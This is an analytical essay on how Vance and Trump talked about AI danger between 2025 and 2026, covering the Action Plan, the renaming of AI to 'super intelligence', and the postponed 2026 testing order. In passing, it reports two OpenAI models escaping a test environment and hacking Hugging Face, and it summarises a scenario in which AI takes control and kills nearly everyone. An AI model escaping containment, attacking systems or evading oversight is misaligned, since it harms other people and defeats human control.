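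Vance was much gloomier about subjects other than the economy. He feared that millions of teenagers would form relationships with chatbots designed to hold their attention, and would then find other people less satisfying because people have needs of their own. He called AI's possible effect on loneliness "profoundly dark and negative", and had discussed some of these worries with the Pope that day. He also said people could "wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity", with their bank accounts no longer safe, and that AI might disrupt communications in space. He said this 11 months before Anthropic announced Mythos, which alarmed him in April 2026.

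Vance mentioned that he had read a paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests. Mowshowitz identifies it as *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research while the United States and China race each other. In one of its two endings, the Americans slow down and keep control of their systems. In the other, they carry on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

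Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Mowshowitz thought Vance seemed open to a pause if China joined, but that is an inference, since Vance only asked what would happen if China refused. Vance then said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Church would.

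The same month, Vance had explained on The Glenn Beck Program, a conservative radio show, why staying ahead of China on AI was, in the programme's summary, a matter of life and death. He gave both hosts the same reason for speed, but only Douthat asked him about losing control.

Vance's answers about chatbots, cybersecurity and loss of control in the Rome interview differ most from his Paris speech. They are more informative than his other answers because they did little for the administration's case. A vice president selling American AI abroad has no reason to add that it may make teenagers lonelier. Mowshowitz doubted that Vance was giving his real opinions earlier in the interview, but thought that he was by this point. Vance again voiced concern about AI in September 2026, when he told a Christian podcaster that there was "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices,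 as reported in Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

There are two reasons for caution. First, both interviewers were Christians, and worries about isolation, marriage and dark energy would have appealed to their audiences. Second, *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, between the speech and the interview. Vance may have been hiding his fears in Paris, or may have acquired some of them later by reading.

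### The Action Plan

Trump had asked for a plan in his order of 23 January, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Kratsios, the science adviser, Sacks, the adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump launched the plan with a speech in Washington. It contains more than 90 policy goals, according to R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025). These goals are recommendations to federal agencies and have no legal force of their own, although Kratsios expected agencies to carry them out within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

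The goals fall under three headings, which the White House called pillars:

- **Innovation.** Agencies should remove rules, support open models, build scientific datasets and get their own staff to use AI. The White House wanted a "try-first" culture across American industry.
- **Infrastructure.** Agencies should exempt data centres from some environmental reviews, open federal land to them, expand the electricity grid and train electricians.
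- **Diplomacy and security.** The government should sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, tighten export controls, and resist Chinese influence in international bodies.

The White House wanted to ask businesses which rules got in their way, and have the Office of Management and Budget work with agencies to revise or repeal them. Officials would also review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, had begun under Biden, and try to change past settlements that burdened AI companies too much.

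The AI Action Plan also proposes keeping federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI laws, while respecting states' right to pass "prudent" ones. It defines neither word. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that Congress had just abandoned a moratorium on state AI laws after a backlash. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that the funding idea might alienate Republicans who value state autonomy. Trump went further in December with his order against state AI laws.

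In Paris, Vance had said that restricting AI's development "now" would paralyse a promising technology. The plan's introduction quotes him, but introduces the quotation with the words "restricting AI development with onerous regulation", which leaves room for regulation that isn't onerous. In his December order, Trump accused Biden of trying to "paralyze" the industry. The repeated verb seems to come from drafters using the same stock phrases, so it is not independent evidence about either man.

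### The order on ideological bias

On the same day, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. Trump's examples included image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which Vance had also complained about in Paris.

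The order covers only what the government buys, and Trump wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work. But government contracts must include the two principles, and a company that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay for removing its model.

The AI Action Plan also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, though CSET notes that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The plan called for government researchers to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

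### Whether the plan dropped safety

After Paris, many people expected the plan to ignore danger. It contains a fair amount of it.

| Danger | What the White House recommended |
|---|---|
| Frontier models that help with cyberattacks or weapons | Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in partnership with developers |
| Models that nobody can explain or predict | A research programme led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and a contest to find flaws |
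| Dangerous organisms made from ordered DNA | Compulsory screening of suppliers' orders and customers for federally funded research |
| Attacks on power, water and other vital systems | A centre for sharing information about AI threats |
| AI failures in critical services | Plans and trained teams for responding to incidents |
| Chinese models with hidden flaws | Government tests for backdoors and other malicious behaviour |
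| Fake evidence in court | Standards for detecting deepfakes |

In the AI Action Plan's section on testing, the White House wrote that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", including help with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It reasoned that because American companies lead, dangerous abilities in their models show what foreign adversaries will soon have. Even a government that cared only about beating China would have wanted these tests for that reason.

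The White House also admitted that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood". It proposed research on *interpretability* (working out why a model gives a particular answer), *control* (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves) and *robustness* (making it hold up against unusual inputs and deliberate attacks). These subjects matter a great deal to people who fear losing control of AI, but the plan's stated reason for studying them was the more modest one that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". Biden's order had described models that evade human oversight through deception. The plan does not describe that danger, although the research it proposes would help with such models.

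The plan's biosecurity section is its toughest. Somebody who uses AI to design a pathogen still has to make it, often by ordering DNA from a company. Companies can screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The Biden administration had asked federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that said they screened orders. The Trump administration wanted a way to enforce screening "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

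Critics could accept all of this and still say that the plan dropped what mattered. Biden had required companies to report on their most powerful models, and the Trump White House proposed no compulsory replacement. Developers could decline testing, and the White House didn't say what should happen if a test found that a model could help to make a weapon. It also encouraged companies to publish their models' weights, although nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. More than 90 labour, consumer and environmental groups backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" in protest at the industry's influence on the official one. Doubts came from the right as well. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a paper from the generally pro-business American Enterprise Institute, listed interpretability among several "high-stakes gaps" that might need more federal involvement, even though the official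 plan has a section on it.

The contrast with the bias order strengthens the critics' case. Under that order, a company selling to the government could lose money if its chatbot broke Trump's neutrality rules, but the plan set no penalty for refusing a test of whether a model could help with biological weapons.

Many specialists in AI risk were nevertheless pleased with the plan. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) praised the sections on interpretability, evaluation and standards, and argued that giving the government the staff and expertise to guard against AI risks should be a bipartisan priority. Americans for Responsible Innovation found six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk, and thought many of its provisions were part of a growing consensus between the parties. At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), one researcher looked forward to the system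 for responding to incidents, and another praised the emphasis on secure military AI.

These groups knew that most of the plan was voluntary. They had probably expected worse after the Paris speech, and groups that hope to influence an administration have a reason to praise what they can. But their main point is correct, because the plan assigns specific work on catastrophic risks to named agencies. The White House still wanted the government to research and test for AI's dangers, but it mostly stopped treating them as a reason to impose duties on AI companies.

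The plan expressed more concern about AI's risks than the speech did, though they were only five months apart and the president, party and donors were the same. This is probably partly because Vance was addressing foreign governments that he wanted to regulate American companies less, whereas the plan, which the national security adviser signed, gave instructions to agencies whose job includes preventing attacks. Trump's June 2026 order on early access to frontier models looks like a sharp reversal when compared with the Paris speech, but it looks more like an expansion of existing policy given that the Action Plan had already recommended that the government test such models in partnership with their developers.

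## One speaker over time: Trump's own words about AI

Trump said very little about AI in his first term, although he signed two orders on it. In his State of the Union address of February 2019, six days before he signed the first, he promised investment in the industries of the future but did not name AI as one of them. His reticence is not surprising, since few voters had knowingly used AI by then, but it leaves almost nothing to compare with his later remarks.

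In February 2024, Trump told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that AI was frightening and might be the most dangerous thing of all. A fake advertisement in which he appeared to endorse a product had unsettled him. Biden had reacted in much the same way to a fake of himself a few months earlier. The two rivals had different parties and donors, and the most likely reason both were disturbed is that the fakes had become convincing. In June, Trump told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI was powerful and alarming, but also that America had to be ahead of China in it.

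During the same campaign, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order. He was thus both frightened of AI and opposed to the main federal attempt to control it months before he returned to office, which makes the change between his 2024 campaign and January 2025 look smaller. His staff had probably drafted the text he signed that January, so it is fairer to compare his 2024 interviews with what he said off script as president.

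### The summit and Chequers

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, Trump spoke at an AI summit in Washington. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025) indexes the speech under about 40 subjects. Many relate to AI policy, such as electricity, chip factories and relations with China. Others are less closely related, including transgender athletes, airstrikes on Iran and Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York. None of the headings is about AI's dangers, though an indexer could have filed a remark on them under the general heading for AI.

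The prepared part of the speech presented the plan and the three orders Trump was about to sign. The two best-remembered passages sound more like his own additions. In one, he complained that the word "artificial" was unfair to the technology. In the other, he compared AI to a newborn baby that the country had to let grow and thrive, without holding it back with bad rules.

Trump's comparison of AI to a baby fits poorly with his opposition to supervision, since babies need a lot of it. The comparison is also fairly close to Obama's light touch of 2016, except that Trump didn't mention adding regulation later, as Obama did.

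Two months later, on 18 September, Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, met business leaders at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Holland, MacAskill and Smout (2025), in *'Taking over the world'*, report that Trump departed from a script celebrating a technology agreement. He said AI was "taking over the world", then looked at the executives and told them that *they* were taking over the world. He told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "I don't know what you're doing here," and the audience laughed. "I hope you're right," he added. "All I can say is, we both hope you're right."

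Trump's remark about AI taking over the world may not mean that he worried about losing control of it. A host might say the same thing to flatter very successful guests, and Trump moved from the machines to the guests within a sentence. He also joked that if the agreement turned out badly he would blame Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary. His admission that he didn't understand the technology seems more sincere, because he gained nothing by it and it was true of nearly everyone in the room. He signed the agreement anyway, and under it Nvidia promised to install 120,000 of its chips in Britain.

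### Questions about danger

Journalists asked Trump about AI's dangers at least three times between December 2025 and July 2026. The first was at the Oval Office signing of his order against state AI laws. Rev's *AI Executive Order* transcribes the event in full, and the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) dates it to 11 December. The second was in another interview with Bartiromo, broadcast on 15 April 2026 and transcribed in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). The third was in an Oval Office exchange on 29 July, which Mitchell's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026) describes.

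| Date | What the journalist asked | What Trump granted | What he added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Does the race with China worry him more, or AI's threat to humanity? | "Both" | Medical research, construction, the lead over China |
| 15 April 2026 | Is Anthropic's model a systemic threat to banks? | "Not systemic", but "we have to be careful with it" | Investment, cures for diseases |
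| 15 April 2026 | Could AI, at worst, undermine confidence in banks? | "Yeah, probably" | It could also make banks safer |
| 15 April 2026 | Should there be safeguards, or a kill switch for AI agents? | "There should be" | The lead over China; AI will be "bigger than the internet" |
| 29 July 2026 | Is he considering controls on AI? | "We're looking at controls" | The lead over China; "I don't want to restrict" |

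Trump's answers follow nearly the same pattern each time. He briefly acknowledges the danger, usually adds "but" or something like it, and spends the rest of the answer on China or AI's benefits.

In December, when the reporter offered Trump a choice between two fears, a threat to humanity and China, he said "both" twice, and that "we want to be very careful with it". He then argued that there were also threats "in the opposite way if we don't do it". AI might make up 50% or 60% of the economy for a time, he said. Within about a minute of starting his answer, he was talking about building permits, saying that trillions of dollars' worth of construction would stop if companies had to satisfy 50 states.

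A second reporter asked Trump what he wanted to agree on with China about AI and national security, and mentioned a Biden-era understanding about keeping AI out of nuclear weapons systems. Trump said that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping talked about AI "quite a bit". When the reporter pressed him for specifics, he switched to reducing the number of nuclear weapons. He sounded as if he had no proposal to describe, though he may have been protecting a negotiation.

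The April interview came shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos. Bartiromo told Trump that Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had called an emergency meeting with the big banks about the model, because hackers might use it to break into banks faster than the banks could respond. Trump talked about the danger for a few sentences, then turned to Powell, whom he was trying to push out, and to the cost of renovating the Federal Reserve's buildings. Bartiromo later brought him back to AI.

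She introduced the phrase "kill switch", meaning a way to shut an AI system down in an emergency. She had asked about safeguards and then about the switch before Trump replied, so his "There should be" could answer either question or both. Reporting that he called for a kill switch is not quite false, but it credits him with an idea that she raised and he accepted in three words, without elaborating.

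By July, two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Mitchell, Trump admitted that things were "freewheeling a little bit" and said "we have to be careful in both ways", by looking at controls while not restricting companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China".

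He also said that China had "virtually no controls". In December he had said that he didn't think China required any approval at all and that its companies "just go and build". This is wrong. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to register chatbots and other generative AI services offered to the public and pass a security assessment, which is stricter than anything in American federal law. The Chinese rules are largely about political content, so they may do little to prevent a hacking spree. But they still undercut Trump's case against restricting American companies, which depends on China restricting nothing.

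### Whether he just agrees with the questioner

A sceptic would say that these answers reveal little, because Trump tends to accept whatever an interviewer puts to him and move on. There is decent evidence for this. The journalist brought up the danger in all five exchanges. When one of them raised two worries, he accepted both, and when Bartiromo suggested a kill switch, he accepted that too.

Still, Trump disagreed with Bartiromo often in the April transcript. He rejected the word "systemic". He refused to end a criminal investigation of Powell, though she raised it several times. When she suggested that a Chinese cyberattack called for some response, he dismissed the idea, saying "They do it to us, we do it to them". He likes Bartiromo and her programme, but he contradicted her when he cared about the answer. So his agreement about safeguards suggests that he either believed it or didn't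 care much.

The points Trump raises unprompted are probably better evidence than the ones he concedes. He brought up China himself at the signing and in July. In April, when Bartiromo began a question by saying that China wanted to beat America in everything from space to AI, he interrupted to insist that America wanted to beat China too. He never raised a danger of AI unprompted in these exchanges. His remark at Chequers comes closest, but it was partly a joke.

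The people in the room may also have influenced what Trump said. Huang was at Chequers and in the Oval Office on 29 July, and Trump mentioned him in his summit speech. In July Trump gave knowing many such people as a reason to leave them alone, and said he did not want to keep them from "doing great work here". But he had said similar things about China in December, when the most prominent technology executive to attend, Tim Cook of Apple, had already left.

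### From "careful" to "hoax"

In September 2026, Trump stopped admitting that AI was dangerous. On Saturday the 12th, Amodei proposed a three-step framework for pacing AI development to allow more time to manage its risks. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, quickly endorsed it, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic safety researcher, had just warned that AI could soon cause human extinction.

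Trump, who was at a golf tournament in Ireland that weekend, said on Sunday that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, as Duster (2026) reports in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. On Monday he went further on Truth Social. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that America had one. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and he mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel". In another post he called the fear that AI might threaten humanity's existence a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*.

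Nine months earlier, he had told a reporter that AI's threat to humanity worried him. AI had not become safer since then, and the OpenAI incident was new evidence that it had become less safe. Yet he sounded less worried in September than he had in December, so events alone do not explain what he said.

People were now asking Trump for something. Talking about a kill switch in an interview committed him to nothing, but Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, with outside audits and international coordination. Amodei's company had also defied the Pentagon in February, and his request came seven weeks before the midterm elections. Some of Trump's allies were under pressure too. TechSpot notes that two Republican candidates, Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio and Mike Rogers in Michigan, supported efforts to halt data centre construction in their states. Trump may have thought that agreeing with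 the warnings would encourage the protesters.

Trump also wrote in these posts that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things. The claim had some basis. In June his administration had kept two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from release for several weeks on national security grounds, according to Mitchell, and OpenAI had said it would restrict a new model at the administration's request. The New Daily adds that American and Chinese officials were planning to meet that month to discuss AI's risks, which suggests that the government did not believe those risks were a hoax.

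### The speech to the United Nations

Eight days after the posts, Trump made a version of the same argument to the UN General Assembly. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He conceded that every major technology "brings challenges", but said the people now claiming AI would kill everyone had earlier claimed everyone would be dead in 12 years because of global warming. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes him using nearly the same line the day before.

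The argument is that the people warning about AI were wrong before, so they are probably wrong now. Such an argument has some force when the people are the same and were wrong the first time, but neither is true here. The 12 years come from a 2018 UN report, which gave that as the time left before the world passed a long-term warming limit of 1.5 degrees. Borenstein points out that the report did not predict that everyone would die. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had warned about both climate and AI. But Altman, Amodei and Musk headed companies that would lose money if AI slowed down, and they had not been climate campaigners predicting doom in 2018.

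Borenstein also quotes Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, who thought Guterres had turned the issue into a science fiction film and Trump had turned it into a "nonissue". Hoffmann wanted a debate about which mechanisms would give people control over powerful autonomous systems. A week later six companies signed Trump's voluntary accord, so Trump was willing to accept some mechanism if it was American and he presided over it.

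The first question Trump took on the day of the accord was who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. Trump had called Amodei a false angel fifteen days earlier. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) counts 3,538 words by Trump that day and 110 by Amodei.

In mid-October Trump urged that AI not be allowed to become "too super", according to RT's *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026). But in early November he said that the risks were exaggerated and could be controlled, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Russian state and give his words in Russian translation, so the exact phrasing deserves little weight. If the reports are roughly right, he had returned to his earlier pattern of acknowledging the danger and then playing it down. "Too super"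 is also about as close as he has come as president to talking about AI that escapes control, if he meant it that way.

### The name

Trump has been more persistent about AI's name than about its dangers. At the July 2025 summit he only complained about the word "artificial". At the signing in December he said he had always thought it should be "SI, Supreme Intelligence", but that somebody had chosen another word "and that's okay with me". In September 2026 he announced at the UN that American documents would say "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. A week later, on 29 September, he signed an executive order that made the change, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

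Trump's order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants may keep the old term. "Super intelligence" means whatever the law already defined as artificial intelligence, so the technology's legal position didn't change. Kratsios, the science adviser, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to say whether it should replace the one in the statute.

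Trump reasoned that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House added in its fact sheet that the old name implied tools that merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy had coined that name in 1955 in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The only consultation cited in the order was a Truth Social poll, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

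In October Trump called anyone who says "artificial intelligence" the enemy, according to Stanciuc's *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* (2026). At the end of November, just after Kratsios's 60 days ran out, Trump said the new term would be mandatory in the United States, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) from Sputnik, another Russian state outlet. The order binds only federal agencies. A president cannot impose a vocabulary on private citizens by executive order, and courts have long protected people from being told what to say.

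Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology while people were calling for limits on it. That explains the timing, but it doesn't explain the choice of word or why Trump had been unhappy with the old name for over a year, since before those calls became loud. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that is far better than people at almost everything, the kind they most fear losing control of, so almost any other term would be better for calming the public.

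It seems more likely that Trump hears "super" as praise. He also likes renaming things. In April he brought up the Gulf of America unprompted, in the middle of an answer to Bartiromo about Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. No donor or voter group is known to have wanted the new name, so it is fairly good evidence about his personality, but it is almost no evidence about his view of AI risk.

It may still affect how people discuss that risk. The order's definition of super intelligence includes even spam filters. TechSpot mentions a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI and threaten its developers with 20 years in prison. If Congress adopted Trump's definition, the usual word for what Sanders wants to ban would also cover all other AI products.

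*All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, an essay by The Steady State and Cash (2026), argues that the name shows Trump has picked up a way of talking common among the technology elite, in which AI is less a tool than a new kind of mind that may come to stand above people. The Steady State is a group of former national security officials, and Steven Cash is a member. Trump's language does resemble that of the technology elite, but he adopted it without their worry. By then, they had largely backed a slowdown because they saw AI this way, and Trump had called their warning a hoax.

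### What stays the same

Trump's level of alarm about AI has changed too much to support the personal explanation. In 2024 he said AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing of all, in December 2025 he described its threat to humanity as one of two worries, and in September 2026 he called it a hoax.

Trump's admissions of ignorance about AI didn't last either. He was clear about his ignorance at Chequers, but a year later he presented his own intelligence as the only safeguard needed. Nothing he said suggests that he had learned much about AI in between.

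Trump's awe at AI is much steadier. He has said that AI is taking over the world and that it is the biggest industry anyone has seen, and in July 2026 he called it "bigger than anything ever was". But this language is weak evidence of what he thinks about AI, because he talks this way about many things. In the April interview he also claimed the greatest economy ever, the best military equipment in the world and the biggest tax cuts in history.

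The fear of coming second to China is more constant. It runs through his remarks from the Logan Paul interview to the posts of September 2026, before audiences as different as wrestling fans and the General Assembly. It fits poorly with his other constant theme, that America leads by a lot, because a country with a large lead could give up some of it for testing without losing the race. One could answer that leads in technology disappear fast and that the point of having one is to keep it, but Trump has never said how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down.

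Trump takes other catastrophic risks seriously. In April he told Bartiromo that oil at $92 a barrel was cheaper than he had expected, and that a much higher price would have been worth paying to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. He said such a weapon could mean that "the world will be blown up". He was accepting a large and certain economic cost to avoid a disaster that might never have happened, which is what people who want to slow AI down are asking him to do. He may think an AI disaster is far less likely, or he may find it easier to believe in dangers that have a foreign government behind them, as Vance seemed to in Paris. Either way, his view of where danger comes from explains his position on AI better than his general willingness to take risks does.

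Trump was never against all control of AI, but he consistently objected to other people having it, whether they were state legislators, foreign diplomats or Dario Amodei. In December 2025 he wanted AI companies to have "one source of approval or disapproval, frankly", and noted with what sounded like envy that China had one vote and that it belonged to President Xi. In September 2026 he rejected control by the United Nations and a slowdown organised by the companies, while boasting of his own government's power to stop them. The Steady State and Cash make a similar point when they object to his claim to be AI's indispensable guardian.

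That attitude is at least consistent, and it helps explain how Trump could call the danger a hoax and preside over a safety accord within 15 days. It is less useful for predicting how strict he will be. A president who wants to make the decision himself, accepts that some care is needed and fears falling behind China could sign a demanding order on testing AI models, sign a weak one, or delay signing. Trump came close to doing all three in May and June 2026.

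## A decision traced step by step: the testing order and the accord of 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration took up an idea its officials had once mocked, that the government should examine the most powerful AI models before release. The draft order that Trump turned down in May was leaked, so anyone can compare it with the one he signed in June.

### Mythos and the April calls

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit *zero-day* flaws, those unknown to a program's own makers, in every major operating system and web browser, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave roughly 50 companies and organisations access so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything similar.

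Officials were already worried before the announcement. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that, a week earlier, Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent had asked technology executives about the security of AI models. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted by Sarkariforms as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, describes an April call on which Vance sounded alarmed. He told the executives that attacks using such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, that local governments could not handle such attacks, and that "we all need to work together on this."

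CNBC and the Journal list slightly different participants. Both include Amodei, Altman and the heads of Google's parent company and Microsoft, but CNBC adds the heads of two cybersecurity companies and the Journal adds Musk. There may have been two calls. In either case, Vance's words come from unnamed people familiar with the conversation. He spoke after a White House briefing on what the new models could do.

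Fourteen months earlier in Paris, Vance had told foreign leaders that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He held the same office under the same president in April 2026, so the briefing is the most likely cause of the change. It also confirmed a fear he already had, as he had told Douthat in 2025 that cybersecurity might soon cease to exist.

Sacks's response is even stronger evidence for the events explanation, because he had long accused people who warn about AI of fearmongering. He had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still advised the White House. Fortune (2026) reports that he asked on his podcast whether Mythos was another of Anthropic's scare tactics, and concluded that the company's warning about hacking was "more on the real side". He reasoned that a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs, and then at combining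 several bugs into an attack.

However, events don't fully explain what the government did that month. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120, partly on security grounds and partly because it feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government users as well. Anthropic denied the second point. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Anthropic's model, yet the government did not scrutinise the expansion of access to it in the same way, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Similar dangers should have led to similar treatment, and part of the reason they didn't may be that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and OpenAI was not.

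### Licence, review or nothing

By early May officials were discussing a formal review of new models. Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went much further on 6 May, saying the White House was studying an order under which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

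This described compulsory licensing, and it stood for about a day before Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers, and that innovators, not bureaucracy, would lead the effort. A week later, disagreements among officials and preparations for Trump's summit with Xi were holding up the order, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

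Some of the disagreements were about which agency would be in charge. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of models, the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role, and Bessent was running much of the response to Mythos from the Treasury. None of the four explanations predicts these disputes. Departments compete for new responsibilities under any president, and this competition delayed the order before any technology executive is known to have called Trump about it.

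On 19 May, when Vance stood in for the president's press secretary, a reporter asked him whether the government needed a mandatory review of new models. Rev's *J.D. Vance White House Press Briefing on 5/19/26* (2026) includes his full answer. He said Trump wanted to win the AI race, and that the administration also wanted to protect people's data and privacy. He worried that "some other bad actor", not its developers, might use Mythos to attack weak points in computer systems. He said the government was working with the companies "in a collaborative way" and trying to "balance that safety against innovation".

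He did not say whether review should be mandatory, but he was now weighing safety against innovation, which he had barely done in Paris. His idea of where danger comes from had changed less. In both places he feared the wrong people getting hold of a powerful tool and did not mention the possibility that the tool might act by itself.

### The postponement of 21 May

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

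Trump told reporters that day that he had delayed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and did not want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI was creating tremendous numbers of jobs and that the order "could have been a blocker".

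The draft probably could not have blocked much, because companies would have decided for themselves whether to give the government access, and the drafters had expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. Sacks made the best case against it. According to press accounts, he told Trump that a voluntary review could turn into a licence in practice, that it would slow releases and help China, and that a later administration might make it mandatory.

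Some of this is reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a participating company would release its model later than a rival that did not take part, and that officials who help choose a model's first users can favour some firms over others. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model qualified and every review took the full 90 days, the government would be examining about six models at once, or about two if the limit were 30 days.

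Sacks's fear about a later administration is less convincing. A future president who wanted compulsory testing would not need to build on Trump's voluntary scheme, because the defence law that Biden used to compel reports is still in force. Cancelling the order also left officials free to keep making demands of Anthropic case by case, an arrangement that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called "opaque and essentially lawless".

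### Who called the president

According to all the reports, Sacks called Trump. One official said Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and had "derailed" the order. The call surprised the White House staff because Sacks had attended briefings on the draft that week and indicated he would not oppose it.

The reports about Musk and Zuckerberg are weaker. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) summarises a Washington Post account in which last-minute calls from all three men convinced Trump not to sign. Musk replied on X, "This is false," and wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta also disputed the report, saying that Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only after the cancellation.

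Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gives a more careful version, in which all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. This could be true even if both denials are true, because Trump made his decision several hours before an afternoon ceremony, and Musk and Zuckerberg could have reached him later that morning. In Semafor's version, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House through sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff. An executive could have influenced the decision that way without calling Trump first.

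Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation", and Axios reported in June that he had not been keen on the order himself. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeats a third explanation, from Politico, that several chief executives could not come to the ceremony and planned to send deputies. That could explain why Trump cancelled the ceremony, but not why he complained about the text.

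Almost everything known about these conversations comes from people whom reporters did not name, including the accounts of what Sacks said on the telephone and of Trump's supposed hatred of regulation. Trump's stated reason, the denials from Musk and Meta, and the two texts are on the record. Many of the articles repeat reporting from Politico and The Washington Post, so there are far fewer witnesses than articles.

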